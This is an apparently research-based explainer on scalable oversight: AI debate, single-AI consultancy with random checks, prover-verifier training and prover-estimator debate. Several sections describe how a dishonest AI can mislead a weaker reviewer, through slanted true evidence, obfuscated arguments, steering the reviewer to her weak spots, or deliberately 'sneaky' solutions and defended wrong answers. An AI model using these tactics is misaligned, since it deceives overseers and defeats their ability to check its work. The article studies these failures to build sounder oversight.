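The claim about the shopping app fails this test badly, because it holds only if all 1,000 final statements pass. Even a person who approves each true statement 99.9% of the time will probably reject at least one. K is about 1,000 here, so K² is about a million, while reading everything would take only 1,000 judgements. An average over a hundred studies of caffeine is much less sensitive, because one wrong decision barely changes it.

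The number of answers the reviewer collects doesn't grow, but it can still be large. Even when K is 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Proofs of this kind are usually designed for simplicity rather than efficiency, so a practical version could probably use far fewer.

### Why the theory treats the reviewer as a black box

All these theorems model human judgement as an oracle. A result relativises if it remains true when everybody involved can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers this property essential for any such result to be relevant to AI safety.

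Without this requirement there would be little need for a second AI system. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a weak reviewer can check any answer to a PSPACE question by questioning a single untrusted system. His method turns the computation into equations. It writes true as 1 and false as 0, replaces "x and y" with xy, and replaces "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The reviewer can then ask for the value of these expressions at numbers that don't stand for true or false, such as x = 17. Two different such formulas have the same value at few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose a lie.

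The method needs an equation for every step, and nobody has an equation for whether a customer would regard something as private. A person can say whether an email address is private, but can't say what the answer would be at x = 17. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that Shamir's theorem is false with some oracles. The same is true of another result, which lets a checker test a suitably encoded certificate by reading just three randomly chosen bits.

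Debate avoids this problem because the argument that a false claim must have a false subclaim holds whatever the words mean, and the debaters only need the oracle's answer to the last question. The company that makes the shopping app therefore doesn't have to define "private data" in a formal language. Its reviewer applies her own standard to one line of code. Another company with a stricter standard could use the same protocol and might reach the opposite verdict.

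The theorems guarantee only that, if the debate works, it gives the verdict that the reviewer's own judgements would have produced if she had checked everything. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this theory defines correctness by human judgements, whereas a real person may carry out a check wrongly.

### Correct verdicts and slanted evidence

A debate may also affect what the reviewer believes about things she wasn't asked to judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue of the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer can truthfully show that it is, using evidence chosen to hint that somebody neglected the maintenance. The reviewer then reaches the correct verdict but also suspects the maintenance crew.

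Holland, Zhu and Xue analysed this mathematically for the protocol with noisy human judgements. An honest proposer can only estimate how people would answer, so the challenger has to tolerate small differences. When K is 1, the challenger objects if the proposer's figure differs from its own estimate by 1/300 or more. A proposer can therefore shift every figure by slightly less than 1/2,400 in a direction that depends on some hidden fact, and still win almost as often as an honest proposer would. Each step reveals very little, but the information adds up over the debate in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift.

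With a shift of that size, the formula suggests that it would take millions of steps to reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, which makes the formal result look rather harmless. But a proposer that argues in ordinary language has far more freedom than the formula allows, because it can choose which true facts to mention, in what order and in what tone. In the bridge example, a few well-chosen sentences are enough.

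They also suggest a partial remedy, in which the challenger could object when the proposer's figures lean in one direction over many steps, even if no single figure is far enough out to justify an objection. With a run of 10,000 steps and K equal to 1, this would expose a steady shift of 1/15,000. Under their assumptions, a proposer with such a shift wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest one with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The debaters do no more work per step than before, but the reviewer has to check the proposer's figures across the whole run, which takes much of the effort the debate was meant to save. The remedy also misses errors that don't lean steadily in one direction.

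Nobody appears to have published a reply yet. The critique doesn't contradict the 2023 theorem, which is about verdicts, but it does mean that readers of a debate's record should be careful about drawing conclusions on anything except the question being debated.

### What the guarantees assume

The theorems describe debaters who play well, and training has to produce them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, including that training has come close to the best possible play. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already warned that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to deal with dishonest opponents because they no longer met any, and then lose to the next one that tried lying.

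*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that debaters may never find a winning strategy, even when one exists. It treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters see only the reviewer's verdicts, not her standards. On some tasks, competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The paper constructs these tasks to prove that competition can fail, so they don't show that it usually does.

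The reviewer also has to be reliable on the small questions that a debate ends with. Debate helps by relying on only one of her judgements instead of 1,000, but the debaters choose which one. Suppose the update is safe and she would judge 999 of the 1,000 final statements correctly. A dishonest challenger who knows her well can lead her to the remaining one every time and win every debate. Her average accuracy therefore matters less than whether she has any weak spots that a debater can reach.

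Her mistakes can also do lasting damage in training. In ordinary machine learning, a hundred wrong labels need not cause many more than a hundred extra mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that in debate, each wrong verdict can cause several mistakes, and on the worst tasks there is no limit to how many. Irving regards systematic human bias as a big issue, because it could lead people to the wrong answer even if they judged every branch of the argument without a debate. A perfect debate would then reach the same wrong answer with less work.

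Finally, the challenger must be able to find the flaw. Irving says that the theory needs some guarantee that the challenger knows what the proposer knows. Developers could try to ensure this by using two copies of the same model, or very similar models, and letting the challenger see the proposer's reasoning. Irving expects a much stronger proposer to find arguments that the challenger can't answer. Chen and colleagues doubt that it is realistic to assume that the two systems are equally capable and that one is truthful.

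Even an equal challenger may have to do a lot of work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a lower bound on the number of human judgements needed to check an argument, counting both those people make and those the challenger predicts. If an argument depends on 1,000 separate statements all being true, and the only way to learn about a statement is to ask for a judgement on it, the challenger and the reviewer together must check at least 800 to be right 90% of the time. The reviewer in the software example could stop after checking one statement because the challenger had already done the searching.

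## Can a reviewer question a single AI and still be protected from false arguments?

Most people who ask an AI system for help have no second system to search its argument for faults. They can question the AI and check some of its answers, but they have to decide for themselves which ones to check. Debate researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and in their experiments reviewers have generally judged less accurately with it than with a debate.

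*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, works out when a reviewer questioning a single AI can limit how often she accepts a false claim. She needs checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing, whatever the AI says. She doesn't need to see inside the AI or know how it reached its answer.

### Random checks of a schedule

Suppose an AI system has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser is the reviewer. Before she asks any questions, she lists everything that the claim requires, which for this small conference comes to 20 requirements. One of them is that Lee's keynote doesn't overlap with Lee's panel. The review then goes as follows:

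1. The schedule, the claim and the records of speakers and rooms stay fixed from now on.
2. The organiser draws one of the 20 requirements at random and asks the AI to show that the schedule meets it.
3. The AI points to the relevant entries, and she compares them with the original records. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and she rejects the schedule.
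4. If the check passes, she raises a running score and draws again from the full list.
5. She accepts the schedule when the score reaches a threshold that she set in advance. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it.

The number of rounds depends on the reviewer's time and attention. If she rejects a schedule because she ran out of rounds, the schedule may still be free of conflicts.

The score starts at 1. If the schedule has exactly one conflict, a random check misses it with probability 19/20, so each passed check multiplies the score by 20/19. If she is willing to accept a false schedule at most 5% of the time, the threshold is 1/0.05, or 20. The score is 19.6 after 58 passed checks and 20.6 after 59, so she accepts after 59. A schedule with one conflict passes all 59 checks with probability (19/20)⁵⁹, which is about 4.8%.

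The score works like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. If the schedule has one conflict, each check either multiplies the score by 20/19, with probability 19/20, or reduces it to zero, so the average score stays at 1. At most one in 20 such reviews can ever reach a score of 20, because otherwise the average would be above 1. The same argument works if some checks are stronger than others, and if the AI adapts its answers to the organiser's earlier questions.

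The chance that a schedule with a score of 20 is free of conflicts depends on how often the AI submits bad schedules, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If 95 of every 100 schedules have a conflict, the organiser will accept four or five of those on average, along with the five good ones. Nearly half the schedules she accepts will then be bad. The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If the AI could submit 20 false schedules in turn, each with a 4.8% chance of acceptance, she would accept at least one about 63% of the time.

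### Questions that earn no evidence

The organiser might also ask why the keynote comes first. The AI could answer equally well if the schedule had a conflict, so even a persuasive answer doesn't change the score. The question still uses up a round, but it may be worth asking because the answer could draw her attention to an entry she should check.

Checks that the organiser chooses because of the conversation have a similar problem. The AI might have steered her towards entries it knows are fine, so nobody can say how likely such a check is to expose a conflict. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc suggest mixing these checks with random ones. For example, in each round the organiser could choose the check at random with probability 1/5 and otherwise follow her suspicions. The AI sees only the question, so it can't tell which kind of check it faces.

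Any failed check still leads to rejection, so a good hunch can expose a false schedule quickly. But when a check passes, she can rely only on the chance that it was random. That chance is 1/5, and a random check finds a single conflict with probability 1/20, so the guaranteed chance of exposing the conflict is only 1 in 100 per round. She would need 299 passes instead of 59 for the same guarantee.

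### A reviewer who makes mistakes

So far the organiser has carried out every check correctly. If she does so only 99% of the time, a schedule without conflicts survives all 59 checks only about 55% of the time, because 0.99⁵⁹ is about 0.55. Her mistakes also make each pass weaker evidence, since she may overlook a conflict in the very entries she is comparing. If a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and she checks correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes with probability at most

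1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.95 and c = 0.99, this is 0.9505, and she needs 60 passes instead of 59. The table gives the results for other levels of reliability.

| Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 95% | 62 | 4% |
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |

These figures assume that her list is complete, that the AI always supplies the right records, and that she is equally reliable throughout. They also assume the worst about her mistakes, which is that any mistake makes a true schedule fail and a false one pass. If the AI also gave an inadequate answer 1% of the time, the 55% would fall to 30%. The theorems are more general, because they allow the reviewer's reliability to change from round to round and to depend on what happened earlier, as long as it never falls below the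 stated minimum for that round.

An organiser with only 20 requirements would do better to check each one once. If each check is 99% reliable, a schedule with no conflicts would pass about 82% of the time, and one with a single conflict would pass at most 1% of the time. Both rates are better than those of random checking, and the checking takes a third of the work.

Longer lists don't help if a false schedule may still have only one conflict. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give the example of a ten-session conference with 100 requirements and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time. She would need 332 passes even if she drew at random in every round. If she had time for only 20 rounds, she would reject every schedule, good or bad.

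Random checks save a lot of work when a false claim has to break many requirements. If a tenth of the requirements fail, 29 error-free random checks will find a failure about 95% of the time, whether there are a hundred requirements or a million.

### Results that a few wrong answers can't change

Chen and colleagues designed protocols for a single AI that rely on this. As in the theory of debate, they treat a task as a long computation that sometimes requires a human judgement. They call the computation robust if changing a small fraction of the judgements can't change the result.

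For example, suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 customer comments and claims that more than half are complaints, but people would count only 4,000. It must have mislabelled at least 1,001 comments, about a tenth of the total, so a reviewer who judges 29 at random will probably catch an error. She also has to stop the AI from changing its labels once she reveals which ones she will check. In one protocol, the AI first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of all its labels, and it can't later produce different labels with the same fingerprint. It then proves, without any need for human judgement, that the labels lead to the claimed result.

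No such protocol can work for every task. If the result depends on every judgement, the AI can hide one false answer among thousands, and the reviewer has to check nearly all of them to find it. Two examples are the claim about the shopping app, which is true only if all 1,000 statements are true, and Chen and colleagues' long legal contract, in which every passage has to be correct.

They suggest that many tasks could become robust if several people answered each question and the majority decided. That helps when judges are careless, but it doesn't help much when the AI lies about their answers. If five people judged each of 1,000 passages, the AI could hide a bad passage by misreporting three of the 5,000 judgements. In a debate, the opponent would point to that passage.

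The protocols also require someone to describe the whole computation in advance. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the tasks that nobody knows how to describe this way.

The follow-up paper *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a saved copy of the AI. The reviewer saves the AI's state once it has settled on its answers and restores it before each new question. The AI then can't adapt its reply to her earlier questions, much as in cross-examination. The method fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere she doesn't reset.

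Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task that queried an image classifier up to 67 million times. Their reviewer, a computer program, needed only about 80 of those queries. But they selected images for which the task was robust. The task was also a simple majority vote, and they acknowledge that the reviewer could have estimated the result without the AI's help by sampling about as many votes. They expect the protocol to be useful when a task processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

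### One large check or several small ones

A reviewer might prefer to check the whole claim at once instead of drawing small checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare these options for a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort. In their model, she is less reliable when a check gives her more to read and keep in mind, and more reliable when she has more expertise or puts in more effort. Small checks are easier, but she has to divide her effort among them, and a true claim has to pass every one.

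Suppose she wants to accept a false claim with probability at most δ and reject a true one with probability at most γ. If there are n equally reliable checks, and the AI answers adequately with probability a, the small checks are guaranteed to meet both targets when

(1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ ≤ δ and (ac)ⁿ ≥ 1 − γ.

Small checks are therefore better when they are easy enough for the reviewer to meet both conditions and the large check is too hard for her to do so.

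Their example is a claim about the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), each with 20 rows and 20 columns. The reviewer could multiply them herself or use a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. In the test, she tosses a coin for each column of the AI's answer, adds up the columns that come up heads, and compares the total with what the original matrices give for the same columns. If an entry is wrong, the totals can match when its column's coin lands heads or when it lands tails, but not both, however the other coins land. The test therefore exposes the error at least half the time.

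The reviewer should have at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10% chance of rejecting a right one. With the reliability the paper assumes, she would multiply the matrices correctly 93.8% of the time, so she could accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time, which is too often. Running Freivalds' test five times lowers this to 3.3%, and she would still accept a right product at least 91.1% of the time. Each test has to be easy, because she must carry it out correctly about 98.9% of the time, whereas 95% would be enough for multiplying the matrices.

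The comparison depends heavily on the assumed difficulty of multiplying the matrices. If multiplying them were half as difficult, the large check would also meet both targets, and it would accept correct products 96.6% of the time, more often than the small checks. The paper's values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in people.

### When AI models play both parts

The paper's experiments also involved no people. They used a procedure from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), earlier work by the same three researchers. One AI model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A second model can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest subclaim, and the exchange can last up to 12 turns. In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the first model never changed it. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level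 science questions, and the researchers used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test.

| Test | Answering model | Reviewing model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
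| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence that an answer was right on the science questions, but not on the harder test, where it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Haiku probably lacked the knowledge to tell a good defence from a bad one. A person who questions an AI about an unfamiliar subject could have the same problem without realising it.

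The researchers also gave Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false defences. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

Haiku missed Sonnet's honest mistakes more often than Sonnet's deliberate lies. One likely reason is that honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where Haiku needs the most help, while the lies covered every question. But training could produce a model that lies far better than one that has only been instructed to deceive.

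None of this tests the theorems, because the reviewing models chose their own questions, kept no score, and could accept an answer without asking anything. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantees don't apply to such models.

### Training an AI to be easier to check

Developers can also try to make an AI's answers easier to check. In an early attempt at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*) trained a large model to play two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. It was rewarded for convincing a much smaller model, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The small model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the researchers repeated the process for several rounds.

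People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained the large model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge. Solutions from the helpful role were about as easy to judge as they had been before training, and more of them were correct. But the model in the helpful role solved roughly 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

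In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided most of the legibility tax by having one model solve each problem and a second rewrite the solution to be easier to check, while keeping the same answer. The solver's solutions were right on 57.0% of the problems, and the rewritten ones on 56.9%. A version of the older method scored 22.3% with the same small models, though Kim and Lee think this may be partly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

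This kind of training could help a reviewer make fewer mistakes, but she still wouldn't know how often a false solution would get past her. Kirchner and colleagues tested their small models against only a limited set of attacks, and some worked. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as training went on.

### Where the error rates come from

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's guarantees depend on error rates that someone has to supply. For the schedule, the chance of exposing a conflict comes from drawing at random from a complete list, and for the matrices, the chance of exposing an error follows from algebra. A proof assistant can supply the error rate for a step written in a formal language.

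The reviewer's own reliability is harder to establish. It has to meet the minimum in every round, however the AI presents its answers, even when they are accurate but arranged in a way that is hard to follow. An average from a study of other reviewers wouldn't show that this reviewer's reliability meets that requirement.

Most informal claims don't even have a complete list to draw from. A reviewer of the argument about the train could draw at random from its four subclaims, but none of them rules out an oncoming train. She also doesn't know how likely she is to discover weak brakes by asking about the brake tests. Developers could estimate this from earlier arguments they know to be true or false, but a new argument may be weak in ways the earlier ones weren't. And people may not agree on what would make some claims false, such as the claim that a news report is fair.

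A reviewer can still question the AI about the train and reject the argument if she finds a false answer. But if she gets ten satisfactory answers about the brakes, she can't calculate how often she would get ten equally satisfactory answers about an unsafe design. Without an opponent, she may also have to think of the oncoming train herself.

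## What if an outline is false but nobody can find the faulty step?

A second AI system could point out a problem that the reviewer has missed. But the theory of recursive debate assumes that when a claim is false, the challenger can tell which of its subclaims is false. In practice, a challenger may be sure that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. An argument is obfuscated if its conclusion is false but neither debater can feasibly find the faulty step.

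Irving and others had worried for years that debating well might take an impossible amount of computing. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the problem also arises when people debate in ordinary language, because a dishonest debater can often create it on purpose, and that they had no solution.

### Debates about physics problems

In experiments by Barnes and colleagues, one person defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one, in front of a reviewer who knew less physics than either. The problems involved things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Earlier in the project, the researchers had worked mostly among themselves so they could improve the rules quickly.

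Reviewers recruited online were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers added an entrance test. A reviewer had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second requirement kept out people who might have solved the problems without the debate. Another person, who didn't see the debate, answered questions about what the problem meant, so that the debaters wouldn't waste time arguing over its wording.

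Dishonest debaters had many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block them.

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| A debater gives vague answers and steers away from weak points. | Each side states definite claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim. |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead. | The other side can dispute which answer the claims support. |
| A debater changes the meaning of a word partway through. | A teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers questions about it. |
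| A debater keeps returning to the same question. | Choosing where the debate continues costs some of the debater's score. |
| A debater claims to be 99.99% sure when 98% would be right. | The score depends on how accurate the probabilities are, instead of on who wins. |

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, which dishonest debaters could build with a simple method. The debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and if it is false, assuming it must make the wrong answer easier to defend. The debater then defends it with more subclaims chosen the same way, and repeats this without needing to know which ones are false.

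Barnes and Christiano give a version in pure logic. Suppose F is false, and the statement A is equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater argues for F by claiming "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can say which. The debater can split each claim again using another uncertain statement and still leave exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

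As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do something similar for every physics problem they studied. The resulting arguments looked much like honest ones, which were also long and depended on many statements. In one comparison, each honest argument already contained about 30 statements when less than half of it had been worked out. The biggest disagreement over any final statement was between one debater who gave it a probability of about 100% and another who gave it 96%. The reviewer would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single statement about physics to side with the honest debater.

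This evidence consists of worked examples, not success rates, and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the examples show that people can build such arguments without special notation or computing power, so a capable AI system trained to win debates could probably discover how to build them too.

### A number with no prime factors

Their simplest example uses the fact that a person can be certain a number isn't prime without knowing its factors. Pierre de Fermat discovered that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime. The calculation doesn't reveal the factors, which are 83 and 97. Computers can quickly run similar tests on numbers with hundreds of digits, but factoring them may take far too long.

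Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater runs a test which shows that the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it is prime and supports this with two subclaims:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor of X or more, other than itself.

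The dishonest debater chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side. Suppose both debaters look only at numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of its two prime factors is in that range, so exactly one subclaim is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one. Anyone who could reliably pick the false subclaim could find the factor by halving the range about 1,000 times.

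The honest debater can only answer that one of the subclaims must be wrong, because the test shows that the number isn't prime. But the dishonest debater can also claim that the honest argument contains a wrong step without saying which one, so a reviewer who knows no number theory hears much the same complaint from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If a skilled opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, but failing to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. In the physics arguments, debaters had no such obvious contrast to point to. An expert who has solved hundreds of problems may find an argument suspicious without being able to give reasons a reviewer can check.

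### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but every step looks equally suspicious to them, so each seems 99% likely to be true. A challenger who has to choose one step will find the flaw 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the reviewer confirms a true step and rules for the dishonest side. Arranging the steps as ten subclaims with ten steps each doesn't help, because the challenger then has to make two choices in a row, each with a 10% chance of being right.

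The reviewer could instead rule for a challenger who says only that there must be a flaw somewhere. But then a dishonest challenger could defeat every true 100-step argument by saying the same thing.

She learns little from each step she checks, so she has to check nearly all of them before she can be confident in the argument. Suppose she starts out thinking that a true argument and an obfuscated one are equally likely. If she checks one random step and it is true, the probability that the whole argument is true rises from 50% to only 50.3%. After she has checked 50 different steps and found them all true, it is 67%, and after 90 it is 91%.

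With only 100 steps, the challenger could check every one and report the flaw. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation this way, because the proposer writes out the whole argument and the challenger has time to examine it. Recursive debate was meant for arguments too long to check in full. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may only be able to trust an argument if it is short enough to search, or if its conclusion can be false only when many steps are false. If so, debaters that run in polynomial time can settle only questions in the complexity class MA, rather than PSPACE or even NEXP as in the earlier theorems. In MA, a fast randomized program can check a certificate for the answer.

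This problem matters because an AI system may reach its answer by shortcuts, while the version people could check is far longer. Even an honest expert could struggle to find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate.

### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the faulty step. One AI system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

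1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
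5. When the subclaims are simple enough, the reviewer judges the last one.

In ordinary recursive debate the opponent chooses where the debate goes next, but here the prover does. It earns points by showing that the estimator is wrong. In each round, its reward is

w × s × (t − p).

In this formula, p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and s is 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it called it about right. In the last round, t is the reviewer's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random using the estimator's probabilities, and t is the verdict that those answers imply. The estimator therefore loses points if its probabilities for the subclaims don't fit its earlier probability for the claim. The weight w grows from round to round and is 1 in the last round. The prover can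 also get a small opening bonus, which is more likely the more the estimator's first estimate favours the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the estimator can give the conclusion a low probability without giving any particular step a low probability.

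The estimator can do better by accounting for how the steps depend on one another. It can assign probabilities as if exactly one of the 100 steps is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each step still gets 99%, but the whole argument gets 0%, which is consistent with an opening estimate of 0%. The prover can't point to any inconsistency, so it has to bet on a single step. If it bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when the step is false. This bet and the opposite one, that 99% is too high, both have an average gain of zero, so a prover that can't find its own flaw gains nothing on average.

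### A true argument with the same score

But an estimator that is 99% sure of each step and treats the steps as independent also gives a true 100-step argument 37%. A dishonest estimator can defend an opening estimate of 0% for a true argument by saying that one of the 100 steps is false and that it doesn't know which. An honest estimator defends the same estimate for a false argument in the same way.

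An honest prover who knows that every step is true can choose any of them and bet that 99% is too low. It wins every time, but gains only 0.01. Whether the estimator gains by lying depends on the size of the opening bonus, which it avoids giving away by starting at 0%. If the bonus is 1/16, the estimator saves 0.0625 and loses 0.01, so it does better by lying. If the bonus is 1/10,000, it loses far more than it saves.

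A small bonus therefore protects the prover, but the bonus is also its reward for being right. With a bonus of 1/10,000, right and wrong answers differ so little in average reward that training might need many thousands of debates to detect the difference.

The protocol therefore favours arguments that would still work despite a few small errors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ (rho). Suppose somebody randomly changes the answers to the subclaims so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the combined verdict is then wrong with probability at most ρε, for every ε and every such way of changing the answers.

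For the 100-step argument, changing one randomly chosen step from true to false makes each answer wrong with probability 0.01 and the verdict wrong with certainty, so ρ is 100. When the debate splits a claim only once, the opening bonus is 1/ρ², which gives the 1/10,000.

Now suppose the claim is that more than half of 120 studies find that a drug works, and 80 of them do. Overturning the majority would require overturning at least 20 of those 80 studies. A dishonest estimator who denies the claim therefore has to give the 80 studies an average probability of at most 75%. The honest prover can choose a study that the estimator puts at 75% or less and gain at least 0.25. Here ρ is 4 and the opening bonus is 1/16, so the estimator loses much more by lying than it saves. But if only 61 of the 120 studies favour the drug, a single mistake overturns the majority. Then ρ is 61, and the argument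 is about as fragile as a proof with 61 steps.

Stability is easier to see in software. A code reviewer who can't find a bug can often still guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests. An honest prover can supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if no single test is convincing. If the code fails and nobody can locate the bug, the estimator has good reason to assign low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

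### What the theorem needs

Stability is only needed to make sure that true answers can win. An honest estimator can still hold its own against a dishonest prover if the argument is unstable. The protocol then errs on the side of rejecting arguments, including true ones. Several other conditions also matter:

- **Decomposition.** The question must be one where either answer, if right, has support that people could in principle check completely. The debaters split this support into at most q subclaims at each of d levels, and everyone agrees beforehand on how to combine the answers.
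- **Provability.** The prover must have a strategy that answers the original question and every subclaim correctly, for all but a small fraction γ of the questions. An AI system that reached the right answer by intuition may fail this condition.
- **Extra computing.** The estimator must be able to use the prover's own abilities many times. The bound on its size grows with 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. For 100 subclaims it has 91 digits, so the debaters would have to split a 100-step argument over several levels.

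If the argument is also ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ of the questions, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average for at least 1 − 2γ of them, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P is the fraction of questions it answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that always gives the wrong answer can therefore be held to an average of at most η. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/256, so the estimator has to be good enough to make η much smaller than that.

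These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the protocol may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The estimator must also have time to adapt to the prover's strategy, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues recommend updating it several times in training for each update of the prover.

The proof that a good estimator exists starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If the prover's abilities can be used to tell these estimates from the true answers on average, the procedure adjusts the estimates slightly and repeats the test. After a limited number of adjustments, the test finds no such difference, and the prover can't exploit any errors that remain. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on questions whose answers are unknown. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists,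 but training still has to find it.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, instead of the overall probability of each. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes responded to the original version in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for general readers by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). The mathematics impressed her, but she thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into subclaims. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

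Jacob Pfau, who was then working on debate at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), asked why. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should be considerably more optimistic after learning that the protocol can stop such arguments from winning. Barnes answered that she had never doubted that part, since anyone can avoid accepting false arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano had posed in 2020 was how to tell obfuscated arguments from long, fragile ones that are true, and she didn't think the new protocol solved their examples.

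The 100-step argument supports her. If the debaters set ρ to 4, the protocol keeps the reviewer from accepting the false version, but also from accepting the true one. Irving wrote that he agreed with her comment, so they disagree less about the result than the paper's title might suggest.

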